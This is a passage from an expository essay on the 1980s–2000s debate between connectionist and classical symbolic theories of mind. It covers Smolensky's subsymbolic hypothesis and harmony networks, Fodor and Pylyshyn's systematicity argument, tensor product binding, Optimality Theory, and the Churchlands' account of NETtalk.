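Subtracting the empty cup removes the container with a handle and leaves the other five. These represent coffee specifically in a cup, since the curved sides and the porcelain come from the cup. Pylyshyn's method would work equally well starting from a can with coffee, a tree with coffee or a man with coffee, and each would leave a different pattern. If the can holds ground coffee, for example, the pattern will not include a hot liquid. None of these patterns is more truly the representation of coffee than the others. Because they overlap, the network treats them in similar ways. Smolensky compares them to family members who resemble one another.

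In a symbolic expression such as *cup with coffee*, the symbol for coffee is the same as in any other expression, and its context is the symbols around it. In the network, the context changes the pattern for coffee itself. The pattern for the whole also doesn't divide cleanly into cup and coffee, because a feature such as brown liquid touching porcelain belongs to the two together.

A rule with *coffee* in its condition is supposed to apply to coffee in the same way in every context. If the network has only a family of similar patterns for coffee, the rule can be roughly true of the network's behaviour without being exactly true in any context. The example shows how this could happen, but it isn't evidence that trained networks work this way, because Smolensky made up the units. He also acknowledged that their meanings are closer to everyday concepts than they should be.

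### Whether the units have fixed meanings

Someone could accept everything so far and still think the classical view holds at a lower level. If each unit stands for a fixed, fine-grained property of the world, the exact description of the network might be a set of rules in an unfamiliar vocabulary. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus, who worked in operations research, at first took this to be Smolensky's position, and they wrote in their commentary on his article that it shocked them. They regarded connectionism as the most serious challenge yet to the idea that intelligence consists of operations on representations, and Smolensky appeared to be bringing representations back at two levels. Fodor and Pylyshyn had read him the same way.

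After a second reading, Dreyfus and Dreyfus changed their minds. They noted that by a "formal" description Smolensky means a mathematical account of a changing system, which need not involve logical operations on fixed symbols. They also explained how a unit can have a meaning without standing for a fixed property. A hidden unit at a given level of activation represents the set of all network inputs that produce that level. It stands for a context-free property only if part of the input determines the unit's activation regardless of the rest.

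The earlier unit, which fires when at least ten of its twenty on-off inputs are on, fails this test. Its firing represents a set of 616,666 input patterns, and no group of nineteen inputs always determines whether it fires, because when exactly nine of them are on, the result depends on the twentieth. Yet "at least ten inputs are on" describes the unit exactly. A network whose units have no context-free meanings can therefore still have an exact description in the concepts of the task, so Dreyfus and Dreyfus's point does not establish hypothesis 8c.

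It is also doubtful that Smolensky held the view they finally attributed to him. Their main evidence is his remark that the activities of the units that make up a symbol change across contexts. But the remark requires only that context change which units are active. In the coffee example, the unit for a hot liquid could still mean the same thing in every context. The input units of the past-tense network do have fixed meanings, because its designers assigned each one a combination of sound features. Smolensky's remark leaves open whether the hidden units of a trained network have fixed meanings too.

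### Exact laws for patterns

If every concept had a single fixed pattern and the network were linear, there would be exact laws about concepts, of the same kind as the laws about units. In a linear network, each unit's activation is the weighted sum of its inputs, with no threshold or other function applied. Smolensky states this result without giving the proof, which is short, and refers to his 1986 work for details. That year he contributed a chapter on neural and conceptual interpretations of networks to the collection *Parallel Distributed Processing*.

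Let a(t) be the list of activations at time t, and let W be the table of weights. A linear network changes according to

a(t+1) = W a(t)

Now let the columns of a matrix P be the patterns for the concepts. There must be as many patterns as units, and no pattern may be a combination of the others. Any state of the network is then a mixture of the patterns,

a(t) = P c(t)

where c(t) lists how much of each pattern is present. Substituting this into the first equation gives P c(t+1) = W P c(t), and multiplying both sides by the inverse of P gives

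c(t+1) = P⁻¹ W P c(t)

This equation has the same form as the original, with amounts of concepts in place of activations and the matrix P⁻¹WP in place of the weights. Each entry in the new matrix specifies how strongly one concept contributes to another at the next step. Rewriting the equation this way is a change of basis. It loses no information, so the equation for the concepts predicts the network's behaviour as exactly as the equation for the units.

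In a small example with two units, each unit's next activation is twice its own current activation plus the other unit's. The pattern A = (1, 1) becomes (3, 3), and the pattern B = (1, −1) remains (1, −1), so the exact law for patterns is that A triples and B stays the same. If the network starts with both patterns at once, its state is A + B = (2, 0). Applying the weights gives (4, 2), and the law for patterns gives the same result, since 3A + B = (4, 2).

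Linear networks can compute only a limited range of things, so most useful networks apply a nonlinear function to each weighted sum. Suppose the two units are not connected to each other, and each passes on a positive value unchanged but turns a negative value into zero. Pattern A alone gives (1, 1) and pattern B alone gives (1, 0), which add up to (2, 1). But if the network receives both patterns together, the output is (2, 0), because the −1 from B cancels the +1 from A before the second unit can turn the negative value into zero. B's contribution depends on how much of A is present, so fixed laws for each pattern separately cannot predict their combined effect.

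There is still an exact description in terms of A and B. Call their amounts α and β. The first unit receives α + β and the second receives α − β, and four rules cover all the possibilities:

| Sums that are negative | New amount of A | New amount of B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | α | β |
| Only α − β | (α + β)/2 | (α + β)/2 |
| Only α + β | (α − β)/2 | −(α − β)/2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The number of rules, however, doubles with every additional unit, so forty units of this kind would need more than a trillion rules for a single step. The formula c(t+1) = P⁻¹ f(P c(t)), where f turns negative values into zero, is much shorter, but it only converts the amounts of the concepts into activations, applies the law for the units, and converts the result back.

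Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields raised the general form of this objection in their commentary on Smolensky's article. They argued that someone who had the patterns for the concepts and the equations for the units could, with enough time, calculate a description in terms of concepts as precisely as they liked. They accused Smolensky of turning a point about computing resources into a principle. This is a fair objection to his summary, in which the intuitive processor "does not admit" an exact conceptual description. It does not refute hypothesis 8c, which concerns whether a description is tractable, because a list of a trillion rules is not.

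Smolensky also had a reason to expect approximate linear laws in nonlinear networks. Each unit in these networks still adds its inputs linearly before applying its function, and the weights in this sum contain what the network knows about its task. He thought this could explain why psychologists had been fairly successful with models in which activation spreads directly from concept to concept.

### A network that usually obeys Ohm's law

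Smolensky's most detailed example is a network that he and Riley described in 1984. It answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if the resistance of one resistor increases. One set of units represents the state of the circuit, including whether the current has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The question sets the values of some of these units, and the network fills in the rest.

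A second set of units, the knowledge atoms, represents combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow. Under Ohm's law, for example, voltage equals current times resistance. Each quantity can go up, go down or stay the same, which makes 27 combinations, and the law allows 13 of them. If the resistance stays the same and the current falls, the voltage has to fall too, so there is an atom for that combination, but there is none for a constant resistance, a rising current and a falling voltage. The network's knowledge of the law consists of all 13 atoms together, and no single unit or connection contains it.

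Every atom has connections in both directions to the units for its combination. Each connection acts as a soft constraint. If the atom is active, the unit should be too, and vice versa, but other constraints can override this. Smolensky's harmony function, H, measures how well a complete state of the network satisfies all the constraints together. The network searches for the highest-harmony state that agrees with the question.

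In a simplified version of the search, the circuit has a battery and two resistors in series. The second resistance goes up, while the first resistance and the battery's voltage stay the same. Five laws apply: Ohm's law for each resistor and for the whole circuit, the law that the resistors' voltages add up to the battery's, and the law that their resistances add up to the total. Let the harmony of a state be the number of these laws it satisfies.

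In the correct answer, the current falls, the voltage across the first resistor falls, and the voltage across the second rises. This state satisfies all five laws, so its harmony is 5. A state in which the current falls but both voltages stay the same violates Ohm's law for the first resistor and satisfies the other four laws, so its harmony is 4. If the network then lowers the first voltage, it satisfies Ohm's law for that resistor, but the two voltages no longer add up to the battery's. Harmony therefore stays at 4 until the second voltage rises as well.

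A network that accepted only improvements could get stuck at such a point. The units in the circuit network are therefore partly random, like those in the past-tense network, and their temperature falls towards zero during the search. If such a network runs for long enough at a fixed temperature T, the probability of each state is proportional to e^(H/T). The correct state is about 1.6 times as likely as a given state with a harmony of 4 when the temperature is 2, and about 148 times as likely when it is 0.2. If the temperature falls slowly enough, the network almost certainly ends in the correct state, but if it falls too fast, the network may stop in a state that violates a law.

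Smolensky reports that the theorems of harmony theory guarantee a correct answer to any well-posed question if the network has unlimited time. It then behaves as if it had Ohm's law written down inside it. With less time, it is more likely to end in the wrong state. If the question provides too little information, several states satisfy all the laws, and the network settles on one of them. If the question contradicts itself, no state satisfies all the laws, and the network searches for one that satisfies as many as possible. A system that reasons strictly from axioms handles both kinds of question badly, because it can deduce anything from a contradiction and may deduce nothing from insufficient information.

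The search also roughly resembles reasoning by rules. The units change their values hundreds of times during one search, and every so often part of the network settles on part of the answer, for example that the current has gone down. Smolensky found that the network settles on these parts in nearly the same order as a symbolic program reaches its conclusions when it reasons step by step from the information in the question.

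The laws of circuits describe this network in conceptual terms, but only under an idealisation, as hypothesis 8c allows. The example is weaker evidence for the claim that no exact conceptual description is available. The designers put in the network's knowledge by hand, and its units represent changes in current and voltage, which any physics student would recognise. In the simplified version, harmony is also defined in the concepts of the task, as the number of physical laws that a state satisfies. The network shows how strict rules can emerge from constraints that are not strict, but not that describing those constraints requires a finer vocabulary.

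A second network illustrates what Smolensky meant by an informal description. He and his colleagues asked people to describe imaginary rooms using a list of 40 features, such as whether the room has a window or contains a toilet, and calculated the network's weights from the answers. When they specified a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network added a coffee cup and a coffee pot, but no fireplace and no computer. Although the network has no unit for kitchens, bathrooms or offices, the typical combination of features for each kind of room is a peak of harmony, so the network behaves as if it had a stored description of a standard bathroom, for example. Smolensky thought it useful to talk about such descriptions, though he thought they might be only metaphors for a subtler process. Here too, however, the units represent things that people have ordinary words for.

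### The weights and the science

Smolensky comes closest to claiming that networks have no short description when he contrasts them with the systems physicists usually study. He writes that a network's weights contain a great deal of information. To illustrate this, he imagines asking a physicist where twenty particular particles will go in a gas of 10,000 particles that all have different masses, with 500,000 different forces between them. The physicist would probably calculate an average for particles with equal masses and random positions, and suggest a computer for anything more. An average is of little use for a network, because the network's response to an input depends on the particular values of its weights.

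This is a remark about the weights, and a network's behaviour can be much simpler than its weights. Rumelhart and McClelland's miniature network had 64 weights, but one sentence describes what it learned: repeat the first two choices and swap the third, except for 1-4-7. The circuit network's answers to well-posed questions also follow from a few laws. Smolensky did not argue that a network's behaviour can never have a short description, and hypothesis 8 doesn't depend on that claim. He even hoped that relatively few principles at the subconceptual level would explain a wide variety of behaviour.

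Smolensky wanted scientists to publish theories rather than tables of weights. He wrote that the science of language should consist of laws stated in words as far as possible, even if a huge set of connection strengths is the best description of what a native speaker knows. Science is a public activity, so it needs knowledge that many people can read and check.

For similar reasons, Smolensky opposed replacing symbolic theory with connectionism, and thought the idea might be a naive form of reductionism. In his view, a successful lower-level theory usually explains why the higher-level theory works where it does, and covers the cases where it fails. He also doubted that networks were ready to replace symbolic models, calling it "far from clear" that they had enough computational power for high-level tasks such as reasoning. In 1990, he argued in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that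 networks could overcome the brittleness of symbolic programs only if researchers found a natural way to build the strengths of symbolic computation into them.

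## 1988 to 2006: the classicists' reply and Smolensky's answer

Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity. They argued that the ability to think one thought generally comes with the ability to think related ones, and that neural networks don't explain why. Smolensky spent much of the next two decades on an answer, which eventually included a theory of grammar he developed with Alan Prince, until then one of his critics.

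### John loves Mary

In a classical system, the representation of *John loves Mary* is a complex symbol whose parts are the symbols for John, loving and Mary. The meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged, and the system's operations respond to the arrangement. For example, an operation can take any expression of the form *P and Q* and return *P*, whatever sentences P and Q are. A system that can build *John loves Mary* already has all the parts of *Mary loves John* and a way to arrange them, so it can build that too.

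Fodor and Pylyshyn compared this with a simple network in which a node for *A and B* excites a node for *A* and a node for *B*. The network draws the right conclusions, but "A and B" is only a label a theorist has written beside the node, and the node for *A* is not part of the node for *A and B*. The connection could as easily have led to a node for *C*. A designer could therefore build a network that represents *John loves Mary* but cannot represent *Mary loves John*. In their view, replacing each node with a pattern over many units does not help if the patterns still have no parts that the network's operations respond to.

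They also contrasted understanding a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist might learn the phrase for "Where is the station?" and not the one for "Where is the hotel?", but native speakers don't have gaps like that.

An older argument, due mainly to Noam Chomsky, is based on the observation that a speaker's knowledge of a language seems to cover an unlimited number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this argument, and pointed out that people can understand longer sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that memory sets the limit. A connectionist can still reject the idealisation to unlimited capacity, since nobody ever understands more than a finite number of sentences. Systematicity requires no such idealisation, because it would need explaining just as much in a mind that could have only a few thousand thoughts.

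Some connectionists had proposed representing a thought as a set of active features, including features that combine a person with a role. *John loves Mary* would be the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. This set differs from the one for *Mary loves John*, but the scheme fails when someone has two such thoughts at once. The set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object, Bill-subject, hates, Sally-object} could represent either *John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally* or *John hates Sally and Bill loves Mary*.

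Fodor and Pylyshyn did not claim that networks are incapable of systematic behaviour. A network can implement any classical machine, as Rumelhart and McClelland had said themselves. The argument is therefore a dilemma, which Brian McLaughlin restated and defended in *Systematicity redux* (2009). If a network has no structured symbols, connectionism does not explain why thought is systematic. If the network explains systematicity by implementing structured symbols, it is a way of building a classical mind and not an alternative to one.

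Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already tried many times to put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. This corrects Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture of their opponents, but it does not escape the dilemma, because a classicist will say that those networks implement classical systems. The premise that thought is systematic is more open to question. It rests on examples any speaker will accept, not on experiments, and it is much more convincing for human language than for animal thought, to which Fodor and Pylyshyn also applied it.

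### Classical systems without stored rules

Rumelhart and McClelland had presented the past-tense network as an alternative to the view that speakers have explicit rules in their heads. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that classicism does not require explicit rules, because a classical system can either store its program as a list of instructions or have the whole program built into its circuits. A pocket calculator can add because of how its circuits are wired, without looking up a rule for addition. Some of a computer's operations must be wired in this way, since a machine that had to look up a rule for everything it did would also need a rule for looking up rules.

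In a classical system, only the structured symbols that the operations work on must be explicit, such as the digits of the numbers the calculator adds. A classicist can therefore accept that a speaker has no stored rule for the past tense, as long as the speaker's mind represents verbs as structured symbols and has some mechanism that responds to their structure.

If this is right, the two sides still disagree about whether mental representations have parts and whether mental processes respond to those parts. The claim that a network contains no stored rules, even if true, does not separate them, and neither does the use of features finer than everyday concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn found it extraordinary that Smolensky seemed to think such features were special to networks, since classical theorists had long analysed speech sounds, word meanings and visual scenes into features.

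### Different levels or a real conflict

In one of the commentaries published with Smolensky's article, Louise Antony and Joseph Levine argued that two of his claims cannot both be true. Smolensky said that connectionism and the symbolic approach really conflict, and also that they describe the mind at different levels. Antony and Levine replied that if the two approaches describe different levels, they do not conflict.

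Antony and Levine then asked what it could mean for a symbolic theory to be approximately true of a network. It could mean that the theory is an idealisation that ignores hardware faults, or that it correctly describes one part of a larger system. But a symbolic theory explains behaviour by positing structured representations and operations that act on their structure. If the network contains neither, the theory at best predicts the right outputs for the wrong reasons. They concluded that if the connections ensure that operations act on that structure, the network simply implements the symbolic theory.

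Smolensky used the term "extremist fallacy" for the assumption that a lower-level theory must either eliminate the higher-level one or implement it. He used "implement" strictly, to mean an exact match like the one between a program and the circuits that run it. Newtonian and quantum mechanics do not match exactly, but physicists can derive Newton's laws from quantum theory as approximations that hold under certain conditions. Smolensky called this relationship refinement, and held that a higher-level theory derived this way gives real, though approximate, explanations.

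Smolensky expected symbolic laws to become exact for networks as the number of units, the strength of the connections, or the time available for a search goes to infinity, or as the overlap between patterns in memory goes to zero.

This answers Antony and Levine's charge of incoherence, since physics does contain theories related as Smolensky described. But it does not show that networks and symbolic theories are related this way. Showing that requires a derivation in each case, and in 1988 Smolensky had one for the circuit network but none for language. He also appealed to his coffee example, but its patterns were invented, so it shows only that approximate constituents are possible.

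### Subsymbols in a symbolic system

In their commentary, Prince and Pinker agreed that good theories need units finer than everyday concepts, but denied that this favours networks. Linguists had described speech sounds with such features for decades, and had used them in systems of rules. In a rule system, a word has its own symbol as well as its features, so some processes can use the features and others can ignore them. In the networks Prince and Pinker criticised, a word is represented only by its features. If a network represents a scene only by which colours and shapes are present, it cannot distinguish a green circle beside a red square from a red circle beside a green square.

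They also rejected the idea that the symbolic theory only approximates an exact account provided by the network. Designers often wired connectionist models by hand to get the behaviour they wanted. A network may have its particular connections because sound changes in language apply to neighbouring sounds, which is a statement in the symbolic theory. Nothing about units and weights in general explains why the network has those connections.

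Smolensky replied that Prince and Pinker had based their case on a single early model. A network could, for example, give each word's pattern a part that serves as its name, so that *ring* and *wring* differ even though they sound alike. Networks with hidden units could also learn their own features. He conceded that blends such as *membled* were a real problem, and thought that a search like the one in the circuit network could force a choice between competing answers. He was more dismissive of the argument that only an all-or-none mechanism could explain all-or-none behaviour, such as the use of *high-sticked* and never *high-stuck*. In his view, attributing such behaviour to all-or-none processes explains nothing, and his programme aimed to explain how it arises from processes that are not all-or-none.

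He also said that linguistics lay outside his subject. His article used "symbolic paradigm" to mean the view that the mind manipulates symbols for concepts people consciously use. He thought that a theory allowing symbols for features of any fineness, and operations of any complexity, was too unconstrained to argue against, since it would include a LISP program that simulates a network. His narrow definition is a reasonable way to make the debate manageable. But if the best symbolic theories of language do not use everyday concepts, refuting the symbolic paradigm in this sense does not refute them.

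### Learning a fact from one sentence

John McCarthy, the inventor of LISP, was more concerned with what networks know after training than with how they learn. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), he asked whether a system could extend its knowledge to take in something new, an ability he called elaboration tolerance. Smolensky's network for rooms has units for features of a single room, such as whether it has an oven. Suppose we want to tell it that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room. The network has no units for relations between rooms, and McCarthy thought we might have to throw it away and build another.

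He also discussed NETtalk, a network with about 20,000 weights that Sejnowski and Rosenberg had trained to read English text aloud. An English speaker who is told in one sentence that, in Chinese names, Q stands for a *ch* sound and X for a *sh* sound can use this information immediately. She can hardly do so by adjusting thousands of connection weights on the spot, but NETtalk can learn only by adjusting its weights.

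Smolensky accepted most of this. He wrote that the networks of the time had barely enough representational power for their intended task and had to be scrapped if the task became slightly harder. He thought a network could handle relations between rooms if its training patterns described whole arrangements of rooms.

He explained the Chinese names using his distinction between the intuitive processor and the conscious rule interpreter. The intuitive processor reads English quickly. When it meets a name beginning with Q or X, it fails to settle on a pronunciation, which gives the slower rule interpreter time to apply the new rule. With practice, the intuitive processor's weights gradually adjust until it can pronounce the names without the rule interpreter. This account makes testable predictions. At first, people should be aware of using the rule, take longer over these names, and do worse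 if they have to think about something else at the same time. They should also make more mistakes if the new rule changes the sound of a letter that is easy to pronounce in English, such as T.

McCarthy objected in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) that the reply does not cover words that look like English words but have a foreign pronunciation in context. The Chinese surname *He*, for instance, rhymes roughly with *duh*. The intuitive processor would settle on the English pronoun before the rule interpreter could act, yet a reader who knows that the text is about a Mr He pronounces the name correctly. Smolensky's account needs some way for context to stop the intuitive processor before it answers, and he had not provided one. The rule interpreter would also have to store a new sentence after hearing it once. Smolensky's basic idea was that a network tuned to a language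 already has a potential peak of harmony for every well-formed sentence, and that hearing the sentence turns this into a real peak, which is a stored memory. He did not know whether a network could do this.

### Encoding a sentence by multiplication

These criticisms all concern one missing ability, which is to represent who is doing what to whom in a way that works for any person in either role. Smolensky gave a general method for this in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He separated a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them. In *John loves Mary*, John fills the role of agent, the one who loves, and Mary fills the role of patient, the one who is loved. Each filler and each role has its own vector, or list of numbers.

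Take these vectors:

- John = (1, 0) and Mary = (0, 1)
- agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1)

The simplest way to combine the fillers is to add them, but this loses their order, which we need. John + Mary and Mary + John are both (1, 1).

The tensor product, written ⊗, combines a filler with a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The results form a matrix with one row for each number in the filler and one column for each number in the role. A network can represent the matrix with one unit for each entry, so this example needs four units. To represent a whole sentence, we add the matrices for its parts. If a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix, then

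John loves Mary = John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

Mary loves John = Mary ⊗ agent + John ⊗ patient = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The two sentences now have different patterns. (The verb would have its own role and add the same matrix to both, so we leave it out.) To find the agent, we multiply each matrix by the agent vector, which here picks out the first column. The first matrix gives (1, 0), which is John, and the second gives (0, 1), which is Mary.

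With these vectors, each of the four units stands for one combination, such as John as agent. That is the same kind of code as Fodor and Pylyshyn's set of features. Smolensky's method also works when the representation is distributed. Let John and agent both be (1, 1), and let Mary and patient both be (1, −1). Then

John loves Mary = [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1] = [2 0; 0 2]

Mary loves John = [1 1; −1 −1] + [1 −1; 1 −1] = [2 0; 0 −2]

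Every unit now helps represent every combination. Multiplying the first matrix by the agent vector gives (2, 2), which is John's pattern at twice the strength.

The method can also represent a sentence inside another sentence, because a role can itself be a tensor product, such as "agent of the first clause". This solves the problem of keeping *John loves Mary* apart from *Bill hates Sally*. However, each level of embedding multiplies the number of units needed. If fillers have 10 numbers and roles have 3, a simple sentence needs 30 units, one level of embedding needs 90, and two levels need 270.

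Reading a filler from the matrix can also go wrong if the role vectors overlap. If we change patient to (0.6, 0.8) in the first set of vectors, *John loves Mary* becomes [1 0; 0.6 0.8]. Multiplying by the agent vector then gives (1, 0.6), which is John with 60% of Mary mixed in. The error disappears as the overlap shrinks to zero, so this is a concrete case of the limits in Smolensky's reply to Antony and Levine. With only two roles, we can also remove the error by reading the matrix with (1, −0.75), which cancels the patient and gives exactly (1, 0). With three roles, some confusion is unavoidable because two numbers are not enough to keep them apart.

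When the roles do not overlap, the network stores and retrieves the sentence without error, and a classicist will naturally say that it implements a classical system. Spreading the pattern over many units does not answer this objection. In his notes, McCarthy imagined an ordinary computer running LISP with a holographic memory, in which no single place holds any one item. He wrote that such a memory would not be a revolution in cognitive science. Smolensky therefore had to show that tensor products differ from classical symbols in some way that matters more than where they are stored.

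### Whether the parts are really there

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, thought that tensor products differed from classical symbols and that the difference was fatal. They pointed out that a classical symbol cannot be present without its parts. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John", so the name is physically there and a machine can respond to it.

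A tensor product representation does not contain its parts in this way. In the distributed example, John as agent is the pattern [1 1; 1 1], with all four units active. The pattern for the whole sentence is [2 0; 0 2], where two of those units are at zero, so the pattern for John as agent is not present in the network. We can recover it by arithmetic, but we can also split [2 0; 0 2] into [2 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 2], which do not represent John or Mary in any role. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the constituents of a tensor product are imaginary, and therefore cannot cause anything or explain why thought is systematic.

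Fodor and McLaughlin had a further objection that does not depend on what counts as present. Smolensky can design a network that can represent *John loves Mary* if and only if it can represent *Mary loves John*, but he could equally design one that can represent *John loves Mary* if and only if it can represent some unrelated thought. An architecture that permits both designs does not explain why minds *must* be systematic, which is what Fodor and McLaughlin wanted explained.

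Smolensky published his main reply in 1995. He accepted that only the activations and weights, and not the constituents, cause anything at each step of the network's processing. But he held that an explanation may also mention things that have no such causal role.

The small network above illustrates his idea. Suppose we connect its four units to four output units, with weights that leave the first column of the matrix unchanged and reverse the sign of the second. *John loves Mary*, [2 0; 0 2], becomes [2 0; 0 −2], which is *Mary loves John*. The network exchanges the roles without first extracting the representation of John or Mary. Physically, it only multiplies each unit's activation by a weight of 1 or −1.

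If any filler f is the agent and any filler g is the patient, the first column of the matrix is f + g and the second is f − g. Reversing the sign of the second column gives g − f, which makes the matrix the one in which g is the agent and f is the patient. The same four weights therefore exchange the roles of any two fillers, including fillers the network has never encountered. Pinker and Prince found this kind of generality missing from the past-tense network, which had nothing that stood for a stem in general. To explain why the weights have this effect in every case, we have to mention fillers and roles, even though neither appears as a separate item in the network.

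The example is a good answer to the claim that constituents must be physically separate to be explanatory. It is less effective against the demand that the architecture guarantee the ability to exchange roles, because I chose the four weights to produce that ability, and a different choice would have produced a network without it. Smolensky answered by making tensor products a principle of the architecture, so that every mind of the relevant kind has them. Classicists may feel that this assumes what it should explain, but their own theory also needs an assumption about design. A classical system could have a grammar that allows John only as an agent and Mary only as a patient. To rule this out, the classicist has to add that the mind's grammar puts both names in the same category.

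Classicists did not accept Smolensky's solution. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, knew of no major classicist who had conceded in print that connectionists had a non-classical explanation of systematicity. After Smolensky's reply, Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, rejected his claim that vectors solve the problem because they encode classical tree structures. Fodor argued that if the structure of the trees explains why thought is systematic, the trees have to be in the mind, and it is not enough that a theorist can translate the vectors into them.

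The classicists and Smolensky agreed about what happens in such a network, but disagreed about whether a structure that exists only as a pattern in the arithmetic is real enough to explain behaviour. No experiment on the network would settle that disagreement.

### From harmony to grammar

Smolensky's other line of work started from harmony, his measure of how well a network's state satisfies its constraints. With Géraldine Legendre and Yoshiro Miyata, he used it around 1990 to describe grammar as a set of numerically weighted constraints. In 1993, he and Prince replaced the weights with a ranking and called the result Optimality Theory, which became one of the main approaches to the sound patterns of language.

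According to the theory, all languages have the same constraints but rank them differently. Speakers can violate a constraint only to satisfy a higher one. Three constraints that apply to a word such as *pat* forbid deleting a sound, adding a sound, and ending a syllable with a consonant. Pronouncing the word as *pat* violates only the ban on final consonants, *pa* only the ban on deletion, and *pati* only the ban on addition. English ranks the ban on final consonants lowest, so its speakers say *pat*. In a language that ranks that ban highest and the ban on addition lowest, speakers say *pati*. Japanese speakers similarly add a vowel when they borrow the English word *bus* as *basu*.

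The ranking is strict. If one candidate violates the top constraint and another does not, the second wins, however badly it does on the lower constraints. In a network, constraints have numerical strengths, and several weak ones can normally outweigh a strong one.

The right weights can make weighted constraints agree with a strict ranking. Suppose three constraints have weights 4, 2 and 1, and the harmony of a candidate is minus the total weight of the constraints it violates. A candidate that violates only the top constraint has a harmony of −4, so it loses to one that violates both of the others, which has −3, as the strict ranking requires. This works for every comparison as long as no candidate violates a constraint more than once. The eight combinations of violations have totals from 0 to 7, and comparing the totals is like comparing binary numbers, where the leftmost digit that differs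 decides which is larger.

The agreement fails when candidates can violate constraints repeatedly. Three violations of the middle constraint add up to 6, so under the weights that candidate now loses to one that violates the top constraint once, with a total of 4. Under strict ranking it still wins. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 restore the agreement for up to nine violations of each constraint, since 9 × 10 + 9 is 99, which is less than 100. No finite weights will work if there is no upper limit on the number of violations. Real words are short enough to limit the number of violations, but nothing about networks requires the weights to grow so steeply. In a 1997 article in *Science*, Prince and Smolensky acknowledged that the known principles of neural computation did not explain why grammars use strict ranking.

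Smolensky and Legendre brought this work together with tensor products in *The Harmonic Mind* (2006), a two-volume book that presents a single architecture for language. A mathematical result connects the two. In a network with symmetric connections, and leaving aside constant factors, the harmony of a pattern a is aᵀWa, where W is the matrix of weights. If a pattern is the sum of two constituents, c and d, then

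H(c + d) = cᵀWc + dᵀWd + 2cᵀWd

The first two terms are the harmony of each constituent alone, and the last depends on the pair. A longer structure has one term for each constituent and one for each pair. We can therefore calculate the harmony of any symbolic structure exactly, without referring to individual units, from a list of statements such as "if a structure contains both c and d, add this amount".

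This looks like the exact symbolic description that Smolensky had said was not available for intuitive processing. In his 1988 reply to the commentators, however, he had allowed that symbolic theories could describe linguistic competence, meaning what a speaker's knowledge implies when we ignore limits of time and memory. His hypothesis 8c concerned the complete process. The equation specifies which symbolic structure has the highest harmony, but not how the network finds it, how long the search takes, or which mistakes the network makes when time runs out. During the search, the network also passes through patterns that do not correspond to any symbolic structure, and the statements about constituents do not describe them. On this view, the symbolic theory describes exactly what the network computes under ideal conditions, but only a description of the units and weights explains how the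 network computes it.

Hypothesis 8c also survives because it covers only descriptions in the concepts that people consciously use, and few speakers consciously think about syllable-final consonants. But Prince and Pinker objected to this restriction in 1988. Optimality Theory, which Smolensky helped to write, is an attempt at an exact symbolic theory of what a speaker knows about language. I think he did concede that such a theory is possible, at least for competence.

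The concession does not necessarily extend to networks that learn. Smolensky and Legendre generally assumed tensor product representations as part of their architecture, so their mathematics shows what follows if a network has them, but not whether a network trained only on examples would develop them.

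## 1987 to 2000: the Churchlands and the claim that networks hold no sentence-like beliefs

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) chose NETtalk's codes for letters and sounds, and training determined everything in between. They built no tensor products or other structure into the hidden units. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that networks like NETtalk offered a first look at knowledge that does not consist of sentences.

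In everyday psychology, we describe what people know in sentences. We say that Smith paid for the vase because he believed that his son had dropped it, and the words after "believed that" identify the belief. The Churchlands regarded this everyday psychology as a folk theory that science might heavily revise or abandon. Classicists such as Fodor hoped to keep it, since the structured symbols they posited could serve as the beliefs.

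### Points and regions

In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), Paul Churchland offered a geometrical alternative. A network's n weights are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional weight space. This point represents everything the network knows at a given time, and learning moves it. The activations of the hidden units are the coordinates of a point in a separate activation space, and the weights determine where each input lands there. For Churchland, a concept is a region of activation space. Inputs that call for the same response land in the same region, with typical examples near the middle.

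On this view, a person's whole theory of the world is a position in the weight space of their brain, rather than a set of sentences. That position divides activation space in a particular way. Churchland still held this view in 1995, when he wrote that the basic units of cognition have nothing "essential to do with sentences and propositions" (quoted in Marcus 2001, *The Algebraic Mind*).

If a theory is a point in weight space, no two people share a theory, because no two brains have the same connection strengths. The division of activation space is a better candidate for what they share, since many settings of the weights can produce the same division. But two brains also have different activation spaces, so Churchland has to explain what makes a region in one the same concept as a region in the other.

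### Inside NETtalk

NETtalk's task is to choose the right sound for a letter in its context. The *a* in *brave* and *gave* is long, but the *a* in *have* is not. The network receives seven letters at a time and produces the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 input units connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units. Of the output units, 21 stand for features of pronunciation, such as voicing, and five for stress and syllable boundaries. There are 16,240 weights into the hidden layer and 2,080 out of it. With a threshold for each of the 309 units, the network has 18,629 adjustable numbers.

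Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the network by backpropagation on 1,024 words from a transcript of a first-grader's speech. At first it produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. After ten passes through the text, listeners could understand it, and after 50 passes it got 95% of the sounds right. Without further training, it got 78% of the sounds right on the next 439 words from the same child.

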